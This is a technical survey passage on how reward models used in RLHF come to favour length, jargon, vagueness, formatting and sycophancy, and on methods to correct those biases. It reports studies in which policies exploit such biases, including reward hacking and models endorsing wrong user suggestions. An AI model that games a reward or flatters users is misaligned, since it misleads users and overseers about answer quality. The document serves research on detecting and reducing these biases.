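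A reward model may learn to favour jargon from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. These answers may also be more expert, which would help them win regardless of the jargon. When a rewriter adds jargon without changing an answer's substance, people mostly prefer the plain version. A reward model that learned to reward jargon itself gets these cases wrong. Different people labelled the training data and judged the rewritten answers, so some of the difference in preferences may come from the raters.

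The team then fine-tuned each reward model on between 500 and 1,000 examples per attribute, most of them constructed. For structure and jargon, a quarter were ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, added so that the training data would not drift too far from real conversations. Changes are in percentage points:

| Attribute | Constructed pairs | Change in how often the models favoured the altered answer | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
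|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from vagueness and jargon, the only attributes whose intervals exclude zero.

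Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but the team's explanation is plausible. Before the correction, the reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The new pairs lowered both preferences, moving them away from the human rate. A developer who had the human judgements could have skipped the correction for these two attributes.

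Correcting for several attributes at once also worked. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for longer versions fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

The human judgements are noisy. Individual judges agreed with the majority on about 72% of the length pairs, after the team dropped ties and split votes, so even an ideal reward model would conflict with some of these verdicts. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise, and they knew what the experiment was about. The largest improvement in the table depends on their judgements. The team also trained no policy on the corrected reward models, so the results cover only a fixed test set.

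### Matching length and matching content

Kim and colleagues built pairs for length alone, at a much larger scale. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write about 19 altered versions per pair. Some versions change the length without changing the meaning, by adding or cutting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, or rephrasing. Others change the meaning at the same length, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information.

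They used the versions with the same meaning to find out which preferences depended on length. A reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B, scored each original pair, then scored altered versions of it in which one answer had been lengthened or shortened. If more than half of the altered versions reversed the model's choice, they concluded that the preference depended on length. This happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. All 49,861 pairs came from the part of the dataset where the longer answer had won, so the share in the whole dataset probably differs.

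Suppose the reference model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once the rewriter has condensed A to B's length. The team adds a training pair in which B beats the condensed A, and another in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The first pair teaches the reward model how B compares with A when A isn't longer, and the second teaches it to recognize better content when length is equal. After removing duplicates, the team had 412,286 training pairs.

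The reference model labels the condensed pair, even though the original dataset marks A as better. The label is therefore only as reliable as that model's judgement of content. This is a weakness, because the team's reward models built on OpenLLaMA-3B did no better than guessing on RewardBench.

The correction removed the preference for length. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. RewardBench accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%, so there is little sign that the model became better at judging content.

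The policies improved more than these scores would suggest. A policy trained with PPO on the corrected reward model beat the reference model's answers 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because the policy trained on the team's version of ODIN wrote answers about as short and won far less often.

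The team also tried a version that takes less compute, training only a small set of added weights and leaving the reward model's final layer frozen. The preference for length did not change, and accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs stayed at 24.8%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also trained only a small set of added weights and did change its models' preferences, so the approach can work. A developer who uses it should measure reliance on the attribute again after training instead of assuming that the new pairs had an effect.

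### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, avoid rewriting answers. They first ran a check worth copying, in which they replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt" or with the prompt of an unrelated question, then scored the same pairs again. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 63.9% of the time with the real prompts, 64.1% with the empty ones and 64.4% with the unrelated ones. Six reward models each picked the same answer in at least 85% of cases whichever prompt they were given, so they can't have been scoring answers on whether they addressed the question. Their scores rose almost linearly with length, and the longer answer was the preferred one in 59.8% of the test pairs.

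The same reward models favoured longer answers but did no better than chance at picking which of two suitable answers obeyed a stated word limit. Cai and colleagues suspected that explicitly teaching a model to judge length would weaken its bias towards longer answers.

Their first attempt added word limits to the prompts of ordinary preference pairs. The reward models quickly learned to check the limit, but their ability to judge content improved only briefly and then got worse. The models learned to rely on checking the limit because it was easier than judging content.

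The method they settled on keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work", the preferred answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 90. Training adds two comparisons:

- The 180-word answer should score higher under the plain prompt than under the same prompt with "in 100 words or less", because it breaks the limit.
- The 90-word answer should score higher under the prompt with the limit than under the plain prompt, because it obeys the limit.

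If x is the plain prompt and x + limit the prompt with the word limit, the added loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x + limit, preferred)) − λ log σ(r(x + limit, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where λ sets how much weight the rejected answers get. The model needs both comparisons. With only the 180-word answers, it could simply lower every score whenever a prompt contains a limit. The 90-word answers reward it for doing the opposite, so it has to compare the answer's length with the limit.

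Both sides of each pair contain the same answer, word for word, so a rewriting model can't introduce other differences, such as added facts or corrected spelling. Cai and colleagues don't need an outside language model to build the pairs. They train on the new pairs together with the original ones, because the new pairs alone don't show which of two answers is better.

To test the reward models on content, they had GPT-4o rewrite a test set so that the preferred answer was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Most ordinary reward models were right less than 60% of the time on this set. Models trained with the prompt comparisons were the most accurate at every size and in every family of language model tested, ahead of ODIN. The policy trained with the same comparisons in DPO had the highest win rate for quality and wrote shorter answers than the policies trained by the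 other methods.

These results support the method, but the reason it works is less certain. None of the added comparisons trains the model to ignore length when the prompt sets no limit, which is the usual case in practice. Developers have to hope that the model generalises to this case, and the balanced test set supports that hope. The model could also learn a shortcut, because in these pairs the better answer always breaks the limit and the worse one always obeys it. A developer could remove this shortcut by also writing limits that the better answer obeys and the worse one breaks. The method suits length particularly well because a program can write a limit and check it. It would be much harder to use for an attribute such as flattery, because a program can't check whether an answer obeys the instruction.

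### How rewriting goes wrong

For most attributes, a model still has to rewrite the answers, and any unintended change it makes goes into the training data. In the sample pair for length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is supposed to add only words, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would find this more useful. If a developer labels such answers as rejected, the reward model learns to penalise detail along with padding.

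Condensing an answer can have the opposite problem and lose something useful. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to check that each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended. It rejected about 0.2% of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning and 1% of those meant to change it. Either GPT-4o-mini is extremely reliable or the classifier misses subtle changes, and we can't tell which from the published figures. A simple check is to have people read a hundred rewrites and count how many gained or lost a fact.

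The correction also depends on how the rewriting model interprets the attribute. When GPT-4o both labels which answers contain jargon and writes the jargon, the reward model learns not to reward GPT-4o's version of jargon. A policy may then learn to use other kinds of technical language that the pairs didn't cover.

In the recipe above, the rewritten answer always loses to untouched text. The reward model could therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style and marking it down, whatever the attribute. This can't have inflated the test results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each test pair. For the same reason, the tests would not reveal a new penalty on GPT-4o's style, which could matter if the policy writes in a similar way. Developers can reduce the risk by having the same model rewrite the winner too, with an instruction to leave the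 attribute unchanged, so that both answers carry its style.

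## Training the reward to be independent of the attribute

The quality of constructed pairs depends on the rewrites in them. A developer who can measure an attribute but can't reliably rewrite answers can keep the original preference pairs and add a penalty to the loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the rewards and the attribute. Researchers call this causal reward modelling because the argument for the penalty comes from causal inference.

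### What an invariant reward is

The aim is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined for text classifiers. The definition carries over to rewards. Let T be a prompt with its answer, Z the attribute, and T(z) the prompt and answer as they would have been if the attribute had had the value z and everything that doesn't follow from it had stayed the same. The reward r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

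r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

If Z is length, a 300-token answer must get the same score it would have received at 150 tokens. This can't be checked with ordinary preference data, because each answer exists at only one length. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that can be tested with such data.

### From a causal graph to a testable condition

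They divide a text into parts according to what causes what. With length as the attribute and the rater's choice as the label, the parts are:

- content that length doesn't affect but that may sway the rater, such as whether the answer names the right drug
- content that changes with length but doesn't sway the rater, such as filler that people skim past
- content that changes with length and does sway the rater, such as a warning that only the longer answer has room for.

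In the causal graph, length affects the filler and the warning, while the drug's name and the warning affect the label. A reward that is invariant to length can depend only on the drug's name. It can't reward the warning, however useful, because the warning is a mediator between length and the label.

The graph also allows length and the label to correlate for reasons outside the text. The pattern an invariant reward produces in the data then depends on whether the text or the label came first.

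A rater usually reads the answers before choosing, so the text causes the label. The drug's name and the answer's length are then separate causes of the label, and they are independent unless something else connects them. If nothing does, a reward that depends only on the drug's name must be independent of length across all answers.

Sometimes the label comes first, as when a developer asks a model for one good answer and one deliberately flawed one. If the model tends to write shorter flawed answers, the answers that name the right drug will also tend to be longer, because both traits depend on the label. An invariant reward will then correlate with length overall but not among answers with the same label, so the condition becomes that the reward is independent of length given the label. The same condition applies when raters read the answers before labeling them but someone later selected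 pairs by both length and label, provided that length affects nothing that matters to quality.

Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty doesn't match the direction of causation. They trained classifiers to predict a review's star rating, which reflects an opinion the reviewer held before writing, and altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a planted signal. With the matching penalty, which holds the label fixed, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions. The unconditional penalty's best result was 2.8%, with much lower accuracy. In another test, on unaltered reviews, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the attribute than no penalty did.

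### Independence without invariance

Meeting the right independence condition doesn't guarantee that a reward is invariant to the attribute. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to long answers and 0 to short ones on cooking questions, and does the reverse on history questions. If long and short answers are each split equally between the two topics, half of the long answers and half of the short ones score 1, so the reward is independent of length and the penalty is zero. Yet switching any answer between long and short changes its reward, and a policy would learn to write long answers about cooking and short ones about history.

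Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, build a case of this kind from two coin flips. They prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change if the attribute changed. They also show that, when all the variables are discrete, the invariant functions in almost every causal model are those that use only what the attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects everything, only constant functions are invariant. Length is close to this case, since adding 100 tokens to an answer can change its detail, structure and tone.

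Balancing the data doesn't produce invariance either. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses an artificial grammar for reviews in which "is" and "isn't" can be equally common in positive and negative reviews. The choice between them then carries no information about the reviewer's opinion, but changing "is delicious" to "isn't delicious" reverses the meaning.

Requiring independence can also be a mistake. In the worked example, quality q and length l have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose this comes from a confounder, such as the writer's skill, and lengthening an answer does nothing for its quality. The ideal reward q is then invariant to length but still correlated with it, so the penalty pushes the model away from q. Among weighted sums of q and l, the penalty is zero only for multiples of q − 0.4l, which is the same overcorrection that came from subtracting a fitted line. Veitch and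 colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their argument assumes that the content unaffected by the attribute is also statistically independent of it, and their procedure discards too much information when a common cause connects the two.

### Comparing rewards between bins

To turn independence into a penalty, a developer needs a number that is zero when two sets of rewards have the same distribution and positive otherwise. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such number. It starts from a measure of similarity between two rewards, for example k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two groups of answers,

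MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

Take two short answers and two long ones:

| Rewards of short answers | Rewards of long answers | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.43 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.35 |

In the last row, both groups have an average reward of 1, so the correlation between reward and length is zero, and a correlation penalty like ODIN's would also be zero. But a short answer has the highest reward, so best-of-N selection would pick it. MMD detects the difference between the groups because it compares their whole reward distributions.

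In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by the attribute, compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the rewards in every pair of bins, and add the sum, weighted by λ, to the usual preference loss. The unconditional version computes this penalty over all answers together, while the conditional version computes it separately for preferred and rejected answers, which holds the label fixed.

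For length, they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins with batches of 128 pairs. Thirty equally filled bins would hold about nine answers each, or about four in the conditional version, so the estimates are noisy. Fewer, wider bins reduce the noise but ignore differences in length within each bin. The bins also mix answers to different prompts, which leaves the same loophole as ODIN's length loss.

### What the MMD penalty achieved

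Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with and without the penalty, then used them to train policies with PPO. The concept-bias rows below give averages over three experiments on film reviews from the website IMDB. In each experiment, the training data paired every positive review with one topic, such as music. The bias score measures how much mentioning that topic shifts the policy's predictions towards positive or negative.

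| Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the planted phrase in all 50 answers (%) | 92.67 | 62.64 | 19.78 |
| Discrimination when the prompt states race and gender | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Discrimination when only a name implies them | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |
| Size of concept bias, IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Accuracy on IMDB reviews that mention the topic (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |

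The planted phrase was "Yes, you are right." It opened 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. Because the experimenters added the phrase according to the label, the conditional penalty is the right choice in theory, and it did much better than the unconditional one. A perfect reward, giving 1 to preferred answers and 0 to rejected ones, would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on those without. The unconditional penalty discourages this difference, which makes the preferences harder to learn, while the conditional penalty does not penalize the perfect reward.

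A prompt counts toward these figures only if all 50 sampled answers contain the phrase, so a policy that used it in 49 of 50 answers to every prompt would score zero. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, 19.78% would correspond to its appearing in about 97% of answers. Prompts surely differ, so the true rate may be far lower, but the table can't show how much less often the phrase appeared in ordinary use. The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the experiment tests whether a reward model picks up a planted phrase, not whether a policy endorses mistakes.

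For length, the team trained 60 policies with various bins, penalty weights and KL coefficients, and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of which used a length penalty. Both versions of the MMD penalty did better on the smoothed win-rate curves and among the best runs. This comparison is fairer than most because the baseline got a search of similar size. Reward models with a heavier MMD penalty also placed shorter answers higher when ranking 50 answers to each prompt.

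In the discrimination test, the policies made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The training data was 35,567 conversations that mentioned demographic groups, sorted into 60 bins by combinations of age, gender and race. Most of the unconditional version's gain came from age, where the discrimination score for implied cases fell from 0.261 to 0.036, while for race it fell only from 0.230 to 0.213. The conditional version raised the score for implied gender discrimination from 0.181 to 0.264.

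On IMDB, the conditional version had the least bias and the worst accuracy. It correctly classified 57.6% of reviews that mentioned the topic and 60.6% of those that didn't, while the ordinary model scored about 74% on both. Random guessing would also show no concept bias, so part of the reduction may reflect a weaker classifier. The conditional version was at least 97% accurate on Yelp restaurant reviews, so the loss of accuracy was not general. Wang and colleagues leave its cause to future work. Developers should always report accuracy alongside the bias score.

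### Penalising shared information

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs). This method trains the reward model to predict preferences while minimising the mutual information between its comparison of two answers and an attribute label b. For length, b indicates whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

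Mutual information is hard to compute for a large model, so they minimise an upper bound in two steps. The comparison depends on the answers only through the features that feed the model's final layer, so it can't contain more information about b than the features do. A small classifier then tries to predict b from the difference between the two answers' features, and the bound is

average log-probability the classifier gives to each pair's own b − average log-probability it gives to the b of randomly chosen pairs.

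Suppose the longer answer won in half the pairs and the classifier always assigns 90% probability to the correct label. The first average is log 0.9, or −0.11. The second is the mean of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20, so the bound is 1.10. The true mutual information is 0.37. If the classifier can do no better than 50%, the bound is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. A weak classifier would also give a value near zero even if the information were still there, so the guarantee depends on how good the classifier is.

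Because b compares two answers to the same prompt, the penalty is more precise than one based on bins, and shifting all the scores on a prompt doesn't affect it. If the penalty reached zero, the preferred answer's lead would have the same distribution whether it was the longer or the shorter one, and the model would be equally accurate on both kinds of pair. The penalty is still too strict if longer answers really are better, because a good reward model would then give them larger leads when they are preferred.

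Li and colleagues tested three attributes with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Attribute | Measure | Ordinary | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| "Yes, you are right." | Accuracy when the rejected answer has the phrase (%) | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Bold text | How often the model prefers the bold version (%) | 89.0 | 51.2 |
| Lists | How often the model prefers the list version (%) | 92.5 | 52.0 |

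The phrase figures come from the most heavily contaminated data, in which 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase and it was in the preferred answer 70% of the time. Adding the phrase to the rejected answers lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and DIR's by one point. DIR was as effective as the separate output of Zhang and colleagues at removing the preference for formatting. Compared with the ordinary model, DIR scored about five points lower in one RewardBench category and six to nine points higher in the other three.

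Length was harder to correct for. The correlation between DIR's reward and length was 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared but only slightly below the ordinary model's. With λ = 1, DIR was right on 88.9% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 47.9% of the hard ones. With λ = 10 the figures were 74.9% and 64.4%, which cut the gap from 41 points to 10.5. The researchers still preferred λ = 1 because accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply at λ = 10, a setting they describe as overcorrection. However, the average RM-Bench score was slightly higher at λ = 10 (70.2 against 69.4). A developer whose policy will face strong optimisation might reasonably choose a value in between.

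After PPO on the λ = 1 model, the policy's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, the best of the length corrections tested. About three-quarters of that gain came from a single trivia benchmark, where several other reward models also produced large gains. Evidence from open-ended answers is more convincing. An AI judge preferred the new policy to the starting one 54.3% of the time, although its answers were shorter (679 tokens instead of 754). The same penalty also works in DPO, where the win rate against the starting policy was 49.1%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary DPO and 46.6% with Park and colleagues' length term. The penalty increased the reward model's training time from 50 to 67 minutes.

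Li and colleagues object that MMD can force functionally different groups of answers towards the same scores. They wrongly describe the penalty as matching preferred answers to rejected ones, but their objection holds where the bins differ in quality.

### Several attributes at once

DIR can correct for a second attribute by adding a second classifier. In a test with length and the planted phrase, correcting for both gave the best RM-Bench score, but each correction was weaker than when used alone. Accuracy against the planted phrase was 88.6% with the phrase correction alone, 84.4% with both corrections and 82.6% with neither.

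Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, designed their method, PRISM, for several attributes from the start. A program measures length and vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. One part of the loss subtracts an amount from the reward gap on each pair. This amount is largest when the two answers have similar attributes, so pairs that the attributes can't explain get more weight in training. Even with the largest coefficient used, 0.1, the weight of a pair with equal rewards rises only from 0.5 to 0.525. Most of the method's effect therefore probably comes from the other part of the loss, which penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute. The attributes rated by GPT-4o include creativity and helpfulness, which developers should leave out of the method because they would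 normally want the reward to track them.

PRISM includes a proof that its loss approaches the best achievable value as the data grows. The proof assumes that changes to an attribute, like rotations, can be combined and undone and never stretch the representation of an answer. Padding a text doesn't obviously meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that the reward belongs to a restricted family of functions, but nothing restricts a large language model to that family.

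As with ODIN, removing the correlation did not close the accuracy gap. On RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but the model was right on 90.6% of easy comparisons and 46.9% of hard ones, a gap of 44 points. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such correction, had a gap of 42. PRISM's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 71.0% against Skywork's 70.1%, and it scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for an ordinary model of the same size.

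### Separating the attribute before training the reward

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) first train a network to compress each text into two sets of variables, one of them independent of the attribute, and to reconstruct the text from both. They then train the reward model on the independent set alone. They prove that this set captures all the attribute-free information if the text is an invertible function of the hidden variables and changing the attribute changes the probability of every event involving the attribute-dependent variables. The reward model also loses information about quality that correlates with the attribute.

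A second theorem shows that the attribute doesn't have to be measured if there are several raters with different tastes. The theorem requires that every rater responds to all the real components of quality and that no spurious attribute sways every rater. If all the raters prefer long answers, the second condition fails and the method would keep length as part of quality.

The team tested only the version with a measured attribute. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data and varied how well it predicted the preferred answer at test time. Worst-case accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for their implementation of Wang and colleagues' penalty, 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.49 for guessing. These were small reward models built on BERT, a 2018 language model, so the result is stronger evidence for the idea than for using the method on a current system.

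### Rewarding relevance to the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid measuring the attribute. They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from any of its answers. The four answers should share the substance of the request, while their quirks of style average out. The reconstruction error measures how far an answer strays from its prompt. Reward training gives a pair more weight if the preferred answer has the smaller error and less weight if it has the larger one.

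The proof assumes that style is independent of the prompt and that an answer's representation is the sum of a content part and a style part. Length violates the first assumption. Contract summaries are longer than instructions for resetting a router, so the decoder can use length as a clue to the prompt.

The decoder placed an original answer closer to the prompt than a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it checks style and relevance rather than quality. Adding the decoder raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. A good refusal of a dangerous request looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold.

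### Choosing a penalty

For a binary attribute, such as whether an answer opens with a compliment, MMD is the simplest choice because the data already falls into two groups and needs no bin boundaries. The unconditional version suits labels that raters gave after reading, and the conditional version suits pairs that someone built or selected by label. If it is unclear how the data was produced, training both is worthwhile because their accuracy on IMDB differed by 30 points.

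For a continuous attribute such as length, DIR's comparison of two answers to the same prompt is a better starting point than bins. Its label treats a difference of 5 tokens the same as one of 500, so a developer may want to apply the penalty only to pairs that differ clearly. The comparison can also miss a preference for medium-length answers, which bins would detect. Bins are necessary for an attribute of the prompt, such as the age of a patient it describes, because both answers share the same value.

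Binning by several attributes at once soon leaves too few examples in each bin. Splitting each of Wang and colleagues' 60 demographic bins into ten ranges of length would make 600 bins, more than a batch of 128 pairs could fill. Training a separate DIR classifier for each attribute avoids this problem, but nobody has shown how the corrections interact with more than two attributes. PRISM's correlation penalty extends to any number of attributes with little extra computation but, like ODIN's, works better when it compares responses to the same prompt.

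## Removing the attribute from a trained model's activations

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained. They have its weights, but they lack its preference data or can't afford to retrain it. They can still subtract a penalty from its scores or edit the activations from which it computes those scores.

### Activations, probes and projection

Each layer of a reward model produces a list of numbers, called activations. Those of the last layer, h, are the features that the final weights w turn into a score:

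r = w · h + a constant.

A linear probe is another weighted sum of the same activations, which comes out high when the answer has a given attribute and low when it doesn't. The simplest one to build needs only averages. The developer averages the activations of answers with the attribute, subtracts the average for answers without it, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p, and p · h measures how far an answer lies along it. Projection removes that part of the activations:

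h_edited = h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes it completely. The model then computes the score from h_edited.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, quality q and length l, and its score is q + 0.5l, the biased reward from the worked example. The developer takes answers with activations (1, 0) and (3, 1) and pads both without changing their content, which gives (1, 2) and (3, 3). The averages are (2, 2.5) with padding and (2, 0.5) without, so the difference is (0, 2), which scales to the unit vector p = (0, 1). The original model gives a good short answer at (2, 0) a score of 2 and a worse long one at (1, 3) a score of 2.5, so the worse answer wins. Projection changes their activations to (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the scores become 2 and 1.

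The result depends on which answers the developer uses to find p. Suppose the developer compares naturally long answers with naturally short ones. Quality and length have a correlation of 0.4, so the long answers are also better on average, and the difference between the two groups' averages points along (0.4, 1). Removing this direction leaves the score 0.69q − 0.28l, which is 0.69 times q − 0.4l, the same overcorrection as subtracting a regression line. To avoid this, the developer has to find p from answers that differ in the attribute but not in quality.

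Projection at the last layer is itself a form of score subtraction, because putting h_edited into the reward formula gives

r_edited = r − α(w · p)(p · h).

The coefficient w · p measures how strongly the model's own weights reward the probe direction, so the developer doesn't have to fit a penalty. If the model doesn't reward padding and the probe measures only padding, w · p is zero and the edit changes nothing, whereas a regression on length would damage the model.

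### Five biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. Four ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Three came from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth was an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To measure length bias, they had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, in per cent, before and after projection:

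| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Expanded, before | Expanded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI 8B (Llama) | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% accuracy came from rewarding length. The four recent models had the opposite bias and were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was the longer one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

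Some of the drop may come from mistakes the language model made while expanding the solutions, because the paper describes checking the solutions only before they were expanded. But projection recovered most of the loss in three of the four models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise solutions, which suggests that length was the main cause.

The reversed bias may be specific to this kind of test. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models' rewards still rose with length, with pooled correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Projection slightly increased these correlations. A developer who measures length bias only on mathematics could therefore correct it in the wrong direction for other uses.

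Overconfidence was a larger problem. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, no model lost more than 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad exam, the Llama-based Skywork model had almost always scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one. After projection, it did so on 65% of questions where it could identify the correct answer and 34% of those where it couldn't. The drop to 34% is an improvement, because a model should favour hedging when it can't identify the answer, but the drop to 65% is a drawback, because a model that can identify the answer should nearly always favour the plain version.

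All five models were also sensitive to the order of a question's answer options. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. Projecting out a separate direction for each position cut the DeBERTa model's standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left the Llama-based Skywork model's at about 7.6.

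In the sycophancy test, the user's message suggested an answer. Reward models endorsed a wrong suggestion on 24% (the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the questions they answered correctly without it.

The last bias is towards the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is weak evidence of bias, since answers typical of a good model may be better.

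### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and answer order low-complexity biases, which a linear edit can largely correct, and sycophancy and model style high-complexity biases, which it can't. They also test the activations directly by training a classifier to detect the attribute, removing the direction it uses, and training a second classifier on what remains. They score each classifier by how often it ranks a random answer with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

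For length, the first classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 across the five models, and the second scored between 0.51 and 0.77. One direction therefore held most of the information about length, although the smallest Skywork model held a good deal of it in other directions.

For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a wrong suggestion from agreeing with a right one, and the first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77. If both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, removing that direction removes both. On BIG-bench questions, the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model gave in to a wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before projection and 16.0% after. When it had first gotten the question wrong by itself, it accepted a right suggestion 57.0% of the time before projection and 16.8% after.

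The evidence that style is complex is weaker. The first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85 and the second 0.53 to 0.62, which resembles the pattern for answer order in some models. Fein and colleagues argue that a linear edit can't fix style, but they don't report trying to remove it.

An earlier study had a more encouraging result on sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on about 400 labelled examples to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations. They then subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward:

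corrected reward = r − λ × probe score.

They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward among answers to the same prompt. To test the penalty, they asked a language model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used best-of-N selection with N up to 32. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like a poem and how often they did when the user claimed to dislike it.

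The effect depended on the reward model. With UltraRM, which learned from human and synthetic preferences, the selected comments became more sycophantic as N grew under the uncorrected reward and less sycophantic under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, a smaller model that learned only from synthetic preferences, the uncorrected reward already reduced sycophancy, and the correction reduced it further.

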